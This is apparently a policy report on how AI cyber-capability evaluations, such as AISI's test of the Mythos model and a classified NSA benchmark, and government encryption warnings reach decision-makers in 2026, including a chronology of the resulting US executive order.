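| Question | AISI's test of Mythos | The American benchmark |
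|---|---|---|
| What did the model have to do? | Carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Secret |
| How well did it do? | 3 of 10 complete runs, later 6 of 10 | Secret |
| What made the test easier than reality? | No active defenders and no penalty for raising alarms | Secret |
| What result counts as too dangerous? | AISI sets no threshold | There is a threshold, but it is secret |
| What happens after a high score? | Nothing automatic | The NSA can designate the model, and the developer can offer access |

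The British result is useful to the owner of a small business because it shows that badly maintained networks are most at risk. AISI followed it with advice to install updates, restrict access and keep good records of activity. An American who learned that the NSA had designated a model would know only that the model had crossed some threshold.

Other researchers can also judge how far to trust AISI's results. AISI has disclosed that its estimates for long tasks depend on just six tasks of eight hours or more, and that few human experts have attempted them. Mythos completed all six every time, so the suite could not measure the model's upper limit. If the NSA's benchmark has similar weaknesses, only people with access to it can take them into account.

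AISI is open about its results but sets no threshold, so ministers and companies have to decide for themselves whether 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts is too many. The American process is supposed to produce an answer to that question, although outsiders cannot see how.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August 2026. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported the announcement, but the White House did not publish the document. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not.

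The case for keeping the tasks secret is strong. A task the NSA built around a real, unrepaired flaw would show an attacker where to look. Publishing the tasks would also spoil them as a test, because future models would learn them in training. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which makes data and tests for AI developers, gave this reason for holding back test data.

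Officials have a weaker but still reasonable case for hiding the threshold. If it were public, a developer that wanted to avoid review could train its model to score just below it, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the United States most. Developers may also share more about unfinished models if they trust officials to keep the details private.

None of this justifies withholding the whole framework. A developer needs to know how to apply, how long an answer takes, who will handle its model and how to dispute a mistake. Publishing those rules would reveal nothing about a weapon or a flaw. If the document contains other sensitive details, officials could remove them.

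Some critics object to how much power the order gives the NSA. The agency's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the framework's credibility, because nobody outside has both the expertise and the authority to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres run by outside organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the checking. These centres already have secure buildings and staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

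This would help, but it would not make the checkers fully independent. The centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to embarrass it. An extra reviewer would also take up time in a review that lasts no more than 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists considers the cost manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist.

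The NSA may have another conflict of interest. On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it will probably want to use some of the models it judges. Its hacking work gives it expertise, but also a reason to value a model's ability to attack.

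The Congressional Research Service is more concerned about gaps in coverage. Developers may decline to take part, the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the danger. Secrecy makes each of these problems harder for outsiders to detect. If the White House says that a review found no problem, the public cannot tell how hard the test was or how many developers declined to take part.

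Companies also have doubts about taking part. Testing could bring closer cooperation with the security agencies, but also more scrutiny of a model's design and training data. A company that cannot read the rules will struggle to weigh the benefit against the risk.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft of the framework, according to Constantin. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the coalition complained that secrecy strengthens the biggest developers. The previews mostly left out smaller companies and those that release their models for anyone to download and modify.

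Starting with the largest developers was practical, since their models were the most likely to cross the threshold. But smaller companies may catch up within months. A company that has seen the rules can plan its tests and release dates around them, while a competitor that hasn't may learn of a requirement only after finishing its model. Developers of freely downloadable models have the most to lose from finding out late, because they cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

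The American testing centre has also become less open. It has stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* from November 2026. In August, members of Congress began asking why, but the government has not given a public reason. Classification alone cannot explain the change, because the centre had previously found results that it could publish. The White House has taken closer control of the centre, so some critics fear that officials could now alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. In October, Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

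### What the government has released since

The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

In late October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test connected with the centre. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67 percent correctly. FedScoop reported that models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. The public can therefore still learn something about chemical risks from the centre's partnerships, although DualChem gives no information about the secret cyber threshold.

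Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six companies volunteered for audits and outside evaluations under the accord they signed on 29 September. Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company is to set up an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These checks are not limited to hacking, so they could find problems that the NSA misses. But developers would not learn from them how to enter the government's review or what would happen there.

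At the same meeting, officials repeated the previous day's reassurance about the encryption discoveries without giving the evidence behind it. A bank's security chief could use the reassurance to decide what to do that week, but could not check whether it was correct.

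## Briefing the people who decide

A test result doesn't affect policy until someone explains it to the official making the decision, who may have ten minutes and no technical training. The briefer has to choose a format, explain what is still unknown, and say where the evidence came from. A mistake at this stage can waste good testing, because misunderstanding an accurate report leaves a minister as badly informed as reading a false one.

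### Four forms of briefing

| Form | What it conveys well | What it costs | How it distorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment | The argument, the evidence and the caveats | Days or weeks of analysts' time, but little of the principal's | Busy people read only the summary, which tends to lose the caveats |
| Spoken briefing | The main point, and answers to the principal's own questions | Preparation, and up to an hour with the principal | A confident speaker sounds better informed, and there may be no record |
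| Live demonstration | That something is possible | Specialists, equipment and rehearsals | One success looks like a reliable ability |
| Exercise | What a crisis would require, and who lacks the authority or information to act | Months of planning, and half a day or more from each player | Players absorb the designers' assumptions |

Other experts can check a written assessment before a decision-maker acts on it, but it also leaks easily, as the Gaither report to Eisenhower did. The summary needs the most care because many readers stop there. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies published a short version of their secret estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that the public version left out phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read like facts. The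 people who ran a test should therefore check the one-page version as well as the full report.

In a spoken briefing, the principal can interrupt with questions, which show the briefer what the principal has not understood. But people remember conversations differently, as the conflicting accounts of Bush's 1941 meeting with Roosevelt show. Leaving a page with the principal and writing a short note of the decision would prevent most such disputes.

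Demonstrations of AI have an extra problem, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model completes an attack 30 percent of the time, as Mythos did in AISI's first test. A principal who watches one live attempt has a 70 percent chance of seeing it fail, and may leave reassured. A presenter who records five attempts beforehand has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>) of getting at least one success to show. In both cases, the audience learns the success rate only if the presenter gives it.

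Exercises take the most time and are the hardest to interpret. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. The facilitators concluded that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to preventing catastrophe. They may be right, but the game's designers chose what racing would lead to, and the sessions had no comparison group.

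RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025) describes an exercise in which players acted as the president's senior advisers during a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents. Their choice of response depended heavily on who was behind the attacks, which they had no quick way to find out. A year later, the American authorities had the same problem when Hugging Face reported an attack by an AI agent whose owner nobody had identified. Exercises seem better at exposing gaps like this than at predicting how AI will develop.

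### The Casagrande demonstration

In the spring of 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small box of test tubes to a White House meeting on AI. Griffin (2024) reported in Bloomberg's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* that the tubes held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had given him the recipe. He told the officials that such tools could help terrorists choose a dangerous agent and get the materials.

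The box made an abstract danger easy to understand. An official who had never used a chatbot could see that the ingredients fitted in one hand and that Casagrande had been able to get them. A written report could have contained the same facts, but officials would have had many other reports to read that week.

The box couldn't show how much the chatbot had contributed. Casagrande was an expert, so he knew what to ask and could recognise a bad answer. The officials also needed to know what he could have done with a search engine and a library, and whether a beginner could have assembled the ingredients. The question about beginners matters more, because obtaining materials is only one step in making a weapon.

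Answering these questions requires a comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton and colleagues at RAND had small teams plan a biological attack. Some teams could use the internet and a chatbot, while others could use only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The study had few teams, tested plans rather than laboratory work, and used 2023 models, so it is weak evidence about later ones. It still came closer than the box to measuring what AI added.

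Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, had worked with Anthropic to test its Claude models, which gave him unusual knowledge of what chatbots could do and a commercial interest in the subject. The officials needed to know about both, though neither makes the demonstration wrong.

A prop can also make an uncertain claim feel proven. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell held up a small vial at the United Nations to show how small an amount of anthrax could do great harm. He was right about the amount, but the vial was not evidence that Iraq had anthrax weapons, and inspectors later found no stockpiles.

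Executive Order 14110, issued about six months after Casagrande's briefing, directed agencies to develop screening for orders of synthetic DNA. Many other people were warning the White House about AI by then, so nobody can isolate the effect of the briefing. Screening was sensible whatever the evidence on chatbots turned out to show, because it also obstructs someone who learned from a textbook.

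### Likelihood, confidence and sources

Vague words about probability have misled officials for decades. In 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimate, later told a State Department official that he put the odds of an attack at about 65 percent. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much less. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

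American analysts now use a common scale, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out in *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015).

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
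| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Readers often misinterpret the directive's probability terms when they see them without numbers. In *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used these terms. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32 percent of the time when they saw only the words, and 66 percent when the range followed each term in brackets. Linking to a table of the ranges helped very little. Briefers should therefore include the range each time they use a term, as in "likely (55–80 percent)".

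Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence reflects how strong the evidence behind the estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Another might give a 50 percent chance that a rival country will have a model like Mythos by spring, but with low confidence because the estimate rests on one informant. A single new report could change the second estimate but not the first. The directive forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence because readers easily confuse "likely" with "high confidence".

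Decision-makers also need to know who supplied the evidence and what that person stood to gain. Before the 2003 Iraq war, almost all American intelligence on supposed mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from one Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. American analysts had not questioned him themselves. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that he had invented his story and that policymakers had not heard about the serious doubts over his reliability. Decision-makers need the same information about the developers and agencies that supply evidence about AI.

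A warning from June 2026 shows what goes missing when officials skip these steps. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote about frontier models' hacking abilities: "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to CyberScoop, they expected abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 to become broadly available within the year, and did not specifically cite any secret sources for the conclusion. The sentence leaves out what will happen, how likely it is, and why anyone thinks so. A sounder version might read:

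> By June 2027, any member of the public will likely (55–80 percent) be able to use a model as good at hacking as Fable 5, measured on the same simulated attacks. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, which rests on how quickly rivals matched earlier models and on test results from developers, who may gain customers when their models look powerful. We would lower the estimate if the leading companies delayed their releases.

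The agencies published no probability, confidence level or reasons, so the ones here are invented. The new version is much longer, but its first sentence works alone if the principal reads no further. It also replaces "months", which is too vague to check, with a forecast that someone can check in June 2027.

### Experiments on officials

Most advice about briefing officials comes from people who have done it and remember their successes. A few researchers have tested briefing methods on working officials.

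*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to give up lottery tickets to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. They preferred studies with larger samples. In the second, the researchers invited a random group of mayors to a short session on reminder letters for taxpayers, a cheap policy backed by good evidence. More than a year later, municipalities whose mayors had learned of the research were about 10 percentage points more likely to be using the letters.

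A briefing can therefore change what a government does. But the letters were an easy case because they cost little, angered few people and fell within a mayor's own powers. A senior official who hears that a frontier model is dangerous usually faces an expensive choice and some opposition.

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested how to get officials' attention by working with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,300 American state legislators. Some legislators received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a comparison group received only a description of the organisation. Stories and expert information each raised engagement, such as clicks on links and interest in a webinar, by roughly 30 percent. Higher engagement does not necessarily mean influence over decisions, but the result suggests that briefers do not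 have to dramatise a technical subject to get attention.

Officials who pay attention may still weigh the evidence badly. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville asked policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops to estimate a programme's effect, then showed them a study's results and asked them to estimate again. Participants responded more to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. An official with the same habits would react to 3 successes in 10 attempts much as they would to 300 in 1,000. Reporting the range of plausible success rates helps only if the briefer also explains what the range means.

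National security officials are also overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by about 2,000 officials from over 40 countries, many of them students at defence colleges. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 percent of the time. Nearly all of them would have scored better by being less certain. About two minutes of training on overconfidence improved their judgements, and such training takes far fewer resources than a classified evaluation.

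*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who read numerical probabilities in a scenario were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering information first, than those who read probabilities expressed in words. Some officials resist numbers because they fear the opposite, that a precise figure will push leaders into rash action. The study also found that when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. The results support giving numbers to leaders, provided that the analysts who produce them get training and feedback.

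### How far this applies to secret briefings

None of these experiments tested a head of government in a secure room, and no published experiment seems to have given senior decision-makers different briefings on AI and compared their decisions. The mayors come closest because they could commit a government, though a small one. Friedman's participants had the right profession, but they answered survey questions with nothing at stake.

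Senior officials are probably also prone to overconfidence and neglect of precision, because these appear in many groups and high office gives no obvious protection. Secrecy could make both worse by excluding outsiders who might object. The effects of stories and invitations are less likely to apply, because a national security adviser does not need an email to become interested and staff select what a president sees.

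In early 2011, American intelligence officials disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Pakistan. Mark Bowden reports in *The Finish* (2012) that their estimates ranged from about 40 percent or lower to 95 percent. President Obama found that the figures hid the uncertainty more than they explained it, and he treated the odds as 50-50. The numbers were not enough because nobody had told him why they differed, a difficulty that the experiments mostly missed. If two agencies disagree about an AI model, their briefer should give one combined estimate and then the piece of evidence behind the disagreement.

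### The encryption statements of 2 December 2026

The NSA called the threat to encryption "significant" in its own statement of 2 December 2026, but in a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office it saw no "immediate and widespread threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* reported that the agencies could not agree. It also quoted Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam, who thought they were "answering different questions".

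The two statements are compatible, partly because spies can store encrypted data to read later. The three offices also denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so they would still have been right if a few systems were in danger that day, or if most systems would be in danger in ten years. The NSA was describing the combined danger from the AI discoveries and from future quantum computers, which work on different principles from ordinary ones and could break much of today's encryption. The NSA's adjective therefore does not show how serious the AI discoveries would be by themselves.

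A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why the same discovery can be urgent for one organisation and not for another. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to move to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old kind. Some data will be exposed too early if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, switching to new encryption will take 4, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 15. The hospital already has a problem, because 20 plus 4 is more than 15. A shop that also needs 4 years to switch, but whose card details expire after 3, is safe because its total is only 7. If a discovery cut the 15 years to 10, neither would be harmed on the day it was announced. The shop would still be safe, but the hospital's secrets would come out five years sooner.

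The risk with digital signatures, which prove that software comes from its real maker, is that an attacker who can forge new ones can install malicious software. Storing old signatures gives an attacker no advantage. The NSA warned in its statement, quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), that the algorithms protecting a device's built-in software may be hard to change once the device is in use. A government that buys equipment with vulnerable algorithms this year may have to replace it later.

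The statements also had partly different audiences. The NSA addressed the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which carry classified and military information. Civilian agencies follow separate instructions. The Office of Management and Budget's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), issued in June, excludes national security systems. But the NSA released its advice publicly and, CBS News reported, described cryptography as essential to "nearly every other facet of modern technology", so it almost certainly expected people other than military contractors to take notice.

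Much of the NSA's urgency also predated the AI discoveries. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA had announced measures on 1 October to protect national security systems from quantum computers, and that its new advisory came shortly before an existing deadline of 1 January. The agency has spent years asking people to upgrade, which gives it a reason to emphasize new evidence, so its urgent language is weak evidence of how serious the discoveries were.

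#### Confusion with Anthropic's research

A third announcement, on 30 November, caused the worst confusion. Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which hides information in mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the American government's new encryption standards rely on it. Anthropic's unreleased Claude models had found a way for a quantum computer to attack some of the underlying problems. The company said there was no immediate threat but that the findings "lower our long-term confidence" in the two standards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*.

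Anthropic's paper was about the replacements for today's encryption, while the NSA was warning about encryption already in use. Readers who thought both were about the same discovery could conclude that the new standards were broken and stop upgrading, even though the NSA wanted them to continue. Matishak and Martin pointed out that the NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

An American official anonymously told reporters that the discoveries were different, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal. Britain publicly confirmed this the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's. Martin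 (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that the NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

In the meantime, people guessed at the NSA's reasons. Nic Carter, a cryptocurrency investor, wondered whether a laboratory had found a way to break current encryption with ordinary computers, or whether the NSA was reacting to the lattice results after all. The headline of Tangermann (2026) was *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, but the agency had not made that claim. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several methods it did not approve for government use, including some common on websites, but it did not say that anyone had broken them.

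#### What readers needed to know

The best explanation that week came from the cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's work. It covered what had changed, what had not, and what news to watch for. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, at the sizes now in use, the new attack would need far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were themselves impractical. The discovery matters because increasing those sizes would add less protection than experts had believed. The group expected someone to improve the attack soon, and said the open question was whether improvements would make the standards take less computation to break in practice. It recommended continuing the move to the new standards in the meantime.

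The review group had the results for two weeks before publication. Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, complained that Anthropic had little reason to keep a harmless finding secret while rumours spread. But outsiders needed time to confirm that it was harmless, and two weeks seems reasonable for four papers of difficult mathematics. Anthropic could have reduced the speculation by announcing earlier that a review was under way.

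The NSA had a harder task, because naming the affected algorithms might have told attackers where to look. That was a good reason not to name them, and perhaps also not to say whether the attack needs a quantum computer. But it doesn't explain why the agency failed to distinguish its warning from Anthropic's paper, since British officials did so a day later without apparent harm.

The NCSC also managed to address both groups of readers in one short statement. It told organisations with valuable data, critical systems or complicated technology to finish their most important upgrades by 1 January 2031. For most other users, it recommended better general security and a "measured approach". The Americans could have combined their two statements in the same way, using only facts that officials had made public by 3 December:

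> AI companies have shown us a valid new discovery that weakens some encryption now in use. It is separate from the research Anthropic published on 30 November and does not pose an immediate and widespread threat. It matters most for information that must stay secret for many years, because adversaries are collecting encrypted data now, and for equipment that will be hard to update. Operators of national security systems should move to the new standards faster. Everyone else should continue upgrading, starting with their most valuable data. We are withholding the details to avoid helping attackers.

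Even this version lacks a probability, a date and a level of confidence, which only the agencies could supply. They could have said, for example, how likely it was that anyone would be able to read protected messages within five years. A hospital needs that figure to estimate *z*. If the analysts had too little evidence for a useful range, they could have said so, and the hospital would still have known to plan for the possibility that *z* was short.

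Senior officials may have received better answers in private. On the day Anthropic published its papers, two House Democrats asked for a classified briefing with AI companies and government agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Most of the people who have to replace the encryption will never attend a classified briefing, so they have only the public wording to rely on.

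## From a briefing on Claude Mythos to an executive order, April to June 2026

The Mythos episode is the best recent test of whether a private briefing can change American policy. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of what outsiders know about the weeks between comes from reporters' anonymous sources, and some of their accounts conflict.

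| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By 29 March | Anthropic warns senior officials about Mythos | Anthropic's statements and unnamed sources |
| Unknown | Vance attends a White House briefing on AI models | Unnamed sources |
| About 1 April, or later that month | Vance and Bessent hold a call with company heads | Unnamed sources, who may be describing two calls |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos | Public statement |
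| 7 April | Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs | Several separate reports from unnamed sources |
| 17 April | Anthropic's chief executive visits the White House | Statements from both sides |
| Late April | White House opposes wider access to Mythos | An unnamed official |
| Early May | Officials discuss reviewing models before release | Unnamed officials, then one on television |
| 21 May | Trump postpones signing the order | Trump's public remarks, with other reasons from unnamed sources |
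| 2 June | Trump signs the order | Official text |

### Warnings before the announcement

Anthropic told the government about Mythos before it told the public, but nobody has published the date of the first conversation. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, put the warnings at least a month before 10 April, earlier than the March article shows. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic said it briefed officials at CISA and the Commerce Department's testing centre, among others, before the launch.

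Officials could also have read about Mythos in the news. In late March, Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft of its announcement, which described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". An official who was worried by the end of the month might have heard about the model from Anthropic, a colleague or the press.

The briefing that helped alarm Vance is the least documented event in the sequence. A May report in the Wall Street Journal places it before his call with company heads, but does not specify when it took place, who briefed him or what evidence they used.

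### One call or two

CNBC reported on 10 April that Vance and Bessent had questioned company heads a week before the release, which would be about 31 March. According to Reuters, that call included the heads of Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. In May, the Journal described a "recent" call in April. It listed the same four AI executives plus Elon Musk, and added Secretary of State Marco Rubio and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross on the government's side.

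A third account, TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*, suggests a much later date. It places the call in the same week as a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, dates Reuters' report of that breach to 22 April.

A single call in the first days of April seems most likely. The Journal described the call as a rare moment for top officials to speak to so many technology executives at once, so two such calls within three weeks would be surprising. It also wrote that the call started the government's response, which makes little sense if the call took place in late April. TheWrap gives no source for its date. None of this is proof, and the date matters because a call around 1 April would mean that Vance and Bessent acted before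 the announcement, which a call around 22 April would not show.

### The banks, Amodei and the limit on access

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave access only to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before rivals produced similar models.

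The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks and were taking precautions. Jamie Dimon, whose bank JPMorgan Chase was one of Anthropic's partners, could not attend.

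The meeting is well established, although the Treasury did not respond to Bloomberg and the Federal Reserve declined to comment. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* cites two other sources, and OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* reports that CNBC also confirmed it. What Bessent and Powell told the bankers is much less certain.

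Three days later on Fox News, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, answered a question about the meeting by saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold back public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement had mentioned talks with officials but no such agreement, and it presented the limit on access as the company's own plan.

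Anthropic was also fighting the government in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even so, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 17 April. Bessent joined them, according to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both sides called the meeting productive, and neither announced a decision. The administration wanted wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

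Four days later a second report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), cited two sources who said that CISA still did not have the model, although other agencies were using it. Anthropic had told CISA what Mythos could do to the country's networks, but the agency could not use the model to find weaknesses in them.

While agencies were asking for access, the White House tried to limit it elsewhere. Anthropic wanted to raise the number of organisations using the model from roughly 50 to 120. The White House was against this, an unnamed official said to the Wall Street Journal in late April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The official cited the risk of misuse, a plausible concern a week after the news of the breach, and the possibility that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. A spokesperson replied that "compute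 is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional organisations with the government, but did not address the security concern, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

### The draft, the delay and the signing

On 1 May, Axios reported that the White House was considering an executive action but had no final draft. Within days, officials told the New York Times that they were discussing a working group of executives and officials, and possibly a formal government review of new models. Platformer said the administration was quietly reviving a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked.

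Hassett then compared the expected process to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Allies of the administration objected, and Wiles wrote the same day that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

By 20 May officials had a draft they considered ready, and they invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

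Trump explained publicly that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China. Unnamed sources said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former chief AI adviser, had called the president without telling other officials, though they disagree on whether he called on Wednesday night or Thursday morning. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in those hours, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Görgen (2026) in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*.

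Some of the sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) suggested a more mundane explanation, that several chief executives could not come. Both accounts could be true, since a poorly attended ceremony is easier to postpone. But Trump's public explanation closely matched the argument Sacks had reportedly made to him, so the calls probably mattered more than the executives' absence.

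Trump signed the order in private 12 days later, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) described the new version as narrower than the earlier one, but in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) found it nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May.

The texts show that both descriptions are fair. The draft printed in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before trusted partners received it. The signed version in the Federal Register reduces that limit to 30 days. The other differences are small, such as adding the commerce secretary to the list of people the agencies must consult. The draft that Trump declined to sign already included the clause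 ruling out compulsory licences.

### What moved the administration

Five explanations are worth testing against this sequence. Each predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Does the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The private briefing | Officials who heard it act before the announcement | Probably, if the call took place around 1 April |
| The public announcement | Most officials act only after 7 April | Yes, except for the call |
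| Pressure from banks | Banks ask for action before officials take it | No sign of it |
| Sacks's departure | Policy changes after he leaves and stalls when he intervenes | Yes, but it does not explain the alarm |
| Public opinion | Action follows rising public concern, and voters can see it | Mostly not |

The private briefing is the best explanation for the first moves. Vance and Bessent had access to inside information and seem to have been the first senior officials to act. Bessent and Powell also could hardly have arranged the bank meeting on the day of the announcement without some warning, even with most of the executives already in town for an industry event.

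The leaked draft weakens this explanation, because the press had reported the main claim about Mythos by 29 March. Officials may also have had stronger evidence that was not public. Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026), relaying an Associated Press report, appeared three weeks after Trump signed the order. If the government ran that test before June, secret evidence may have influenced the order more than the public record suggests.

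The announcement could explain most of what followed. The Hill's *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026) described a response involving leaders across several agencies by mid-April. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, told the newspaper that people in the administration were discovering that AI progress had not levelled off, though some of them had predicted the previous summer that it would. He added that the administration "was not prepared to deal with this". A public announcement also makes inaction harder to defend than a private warning does.

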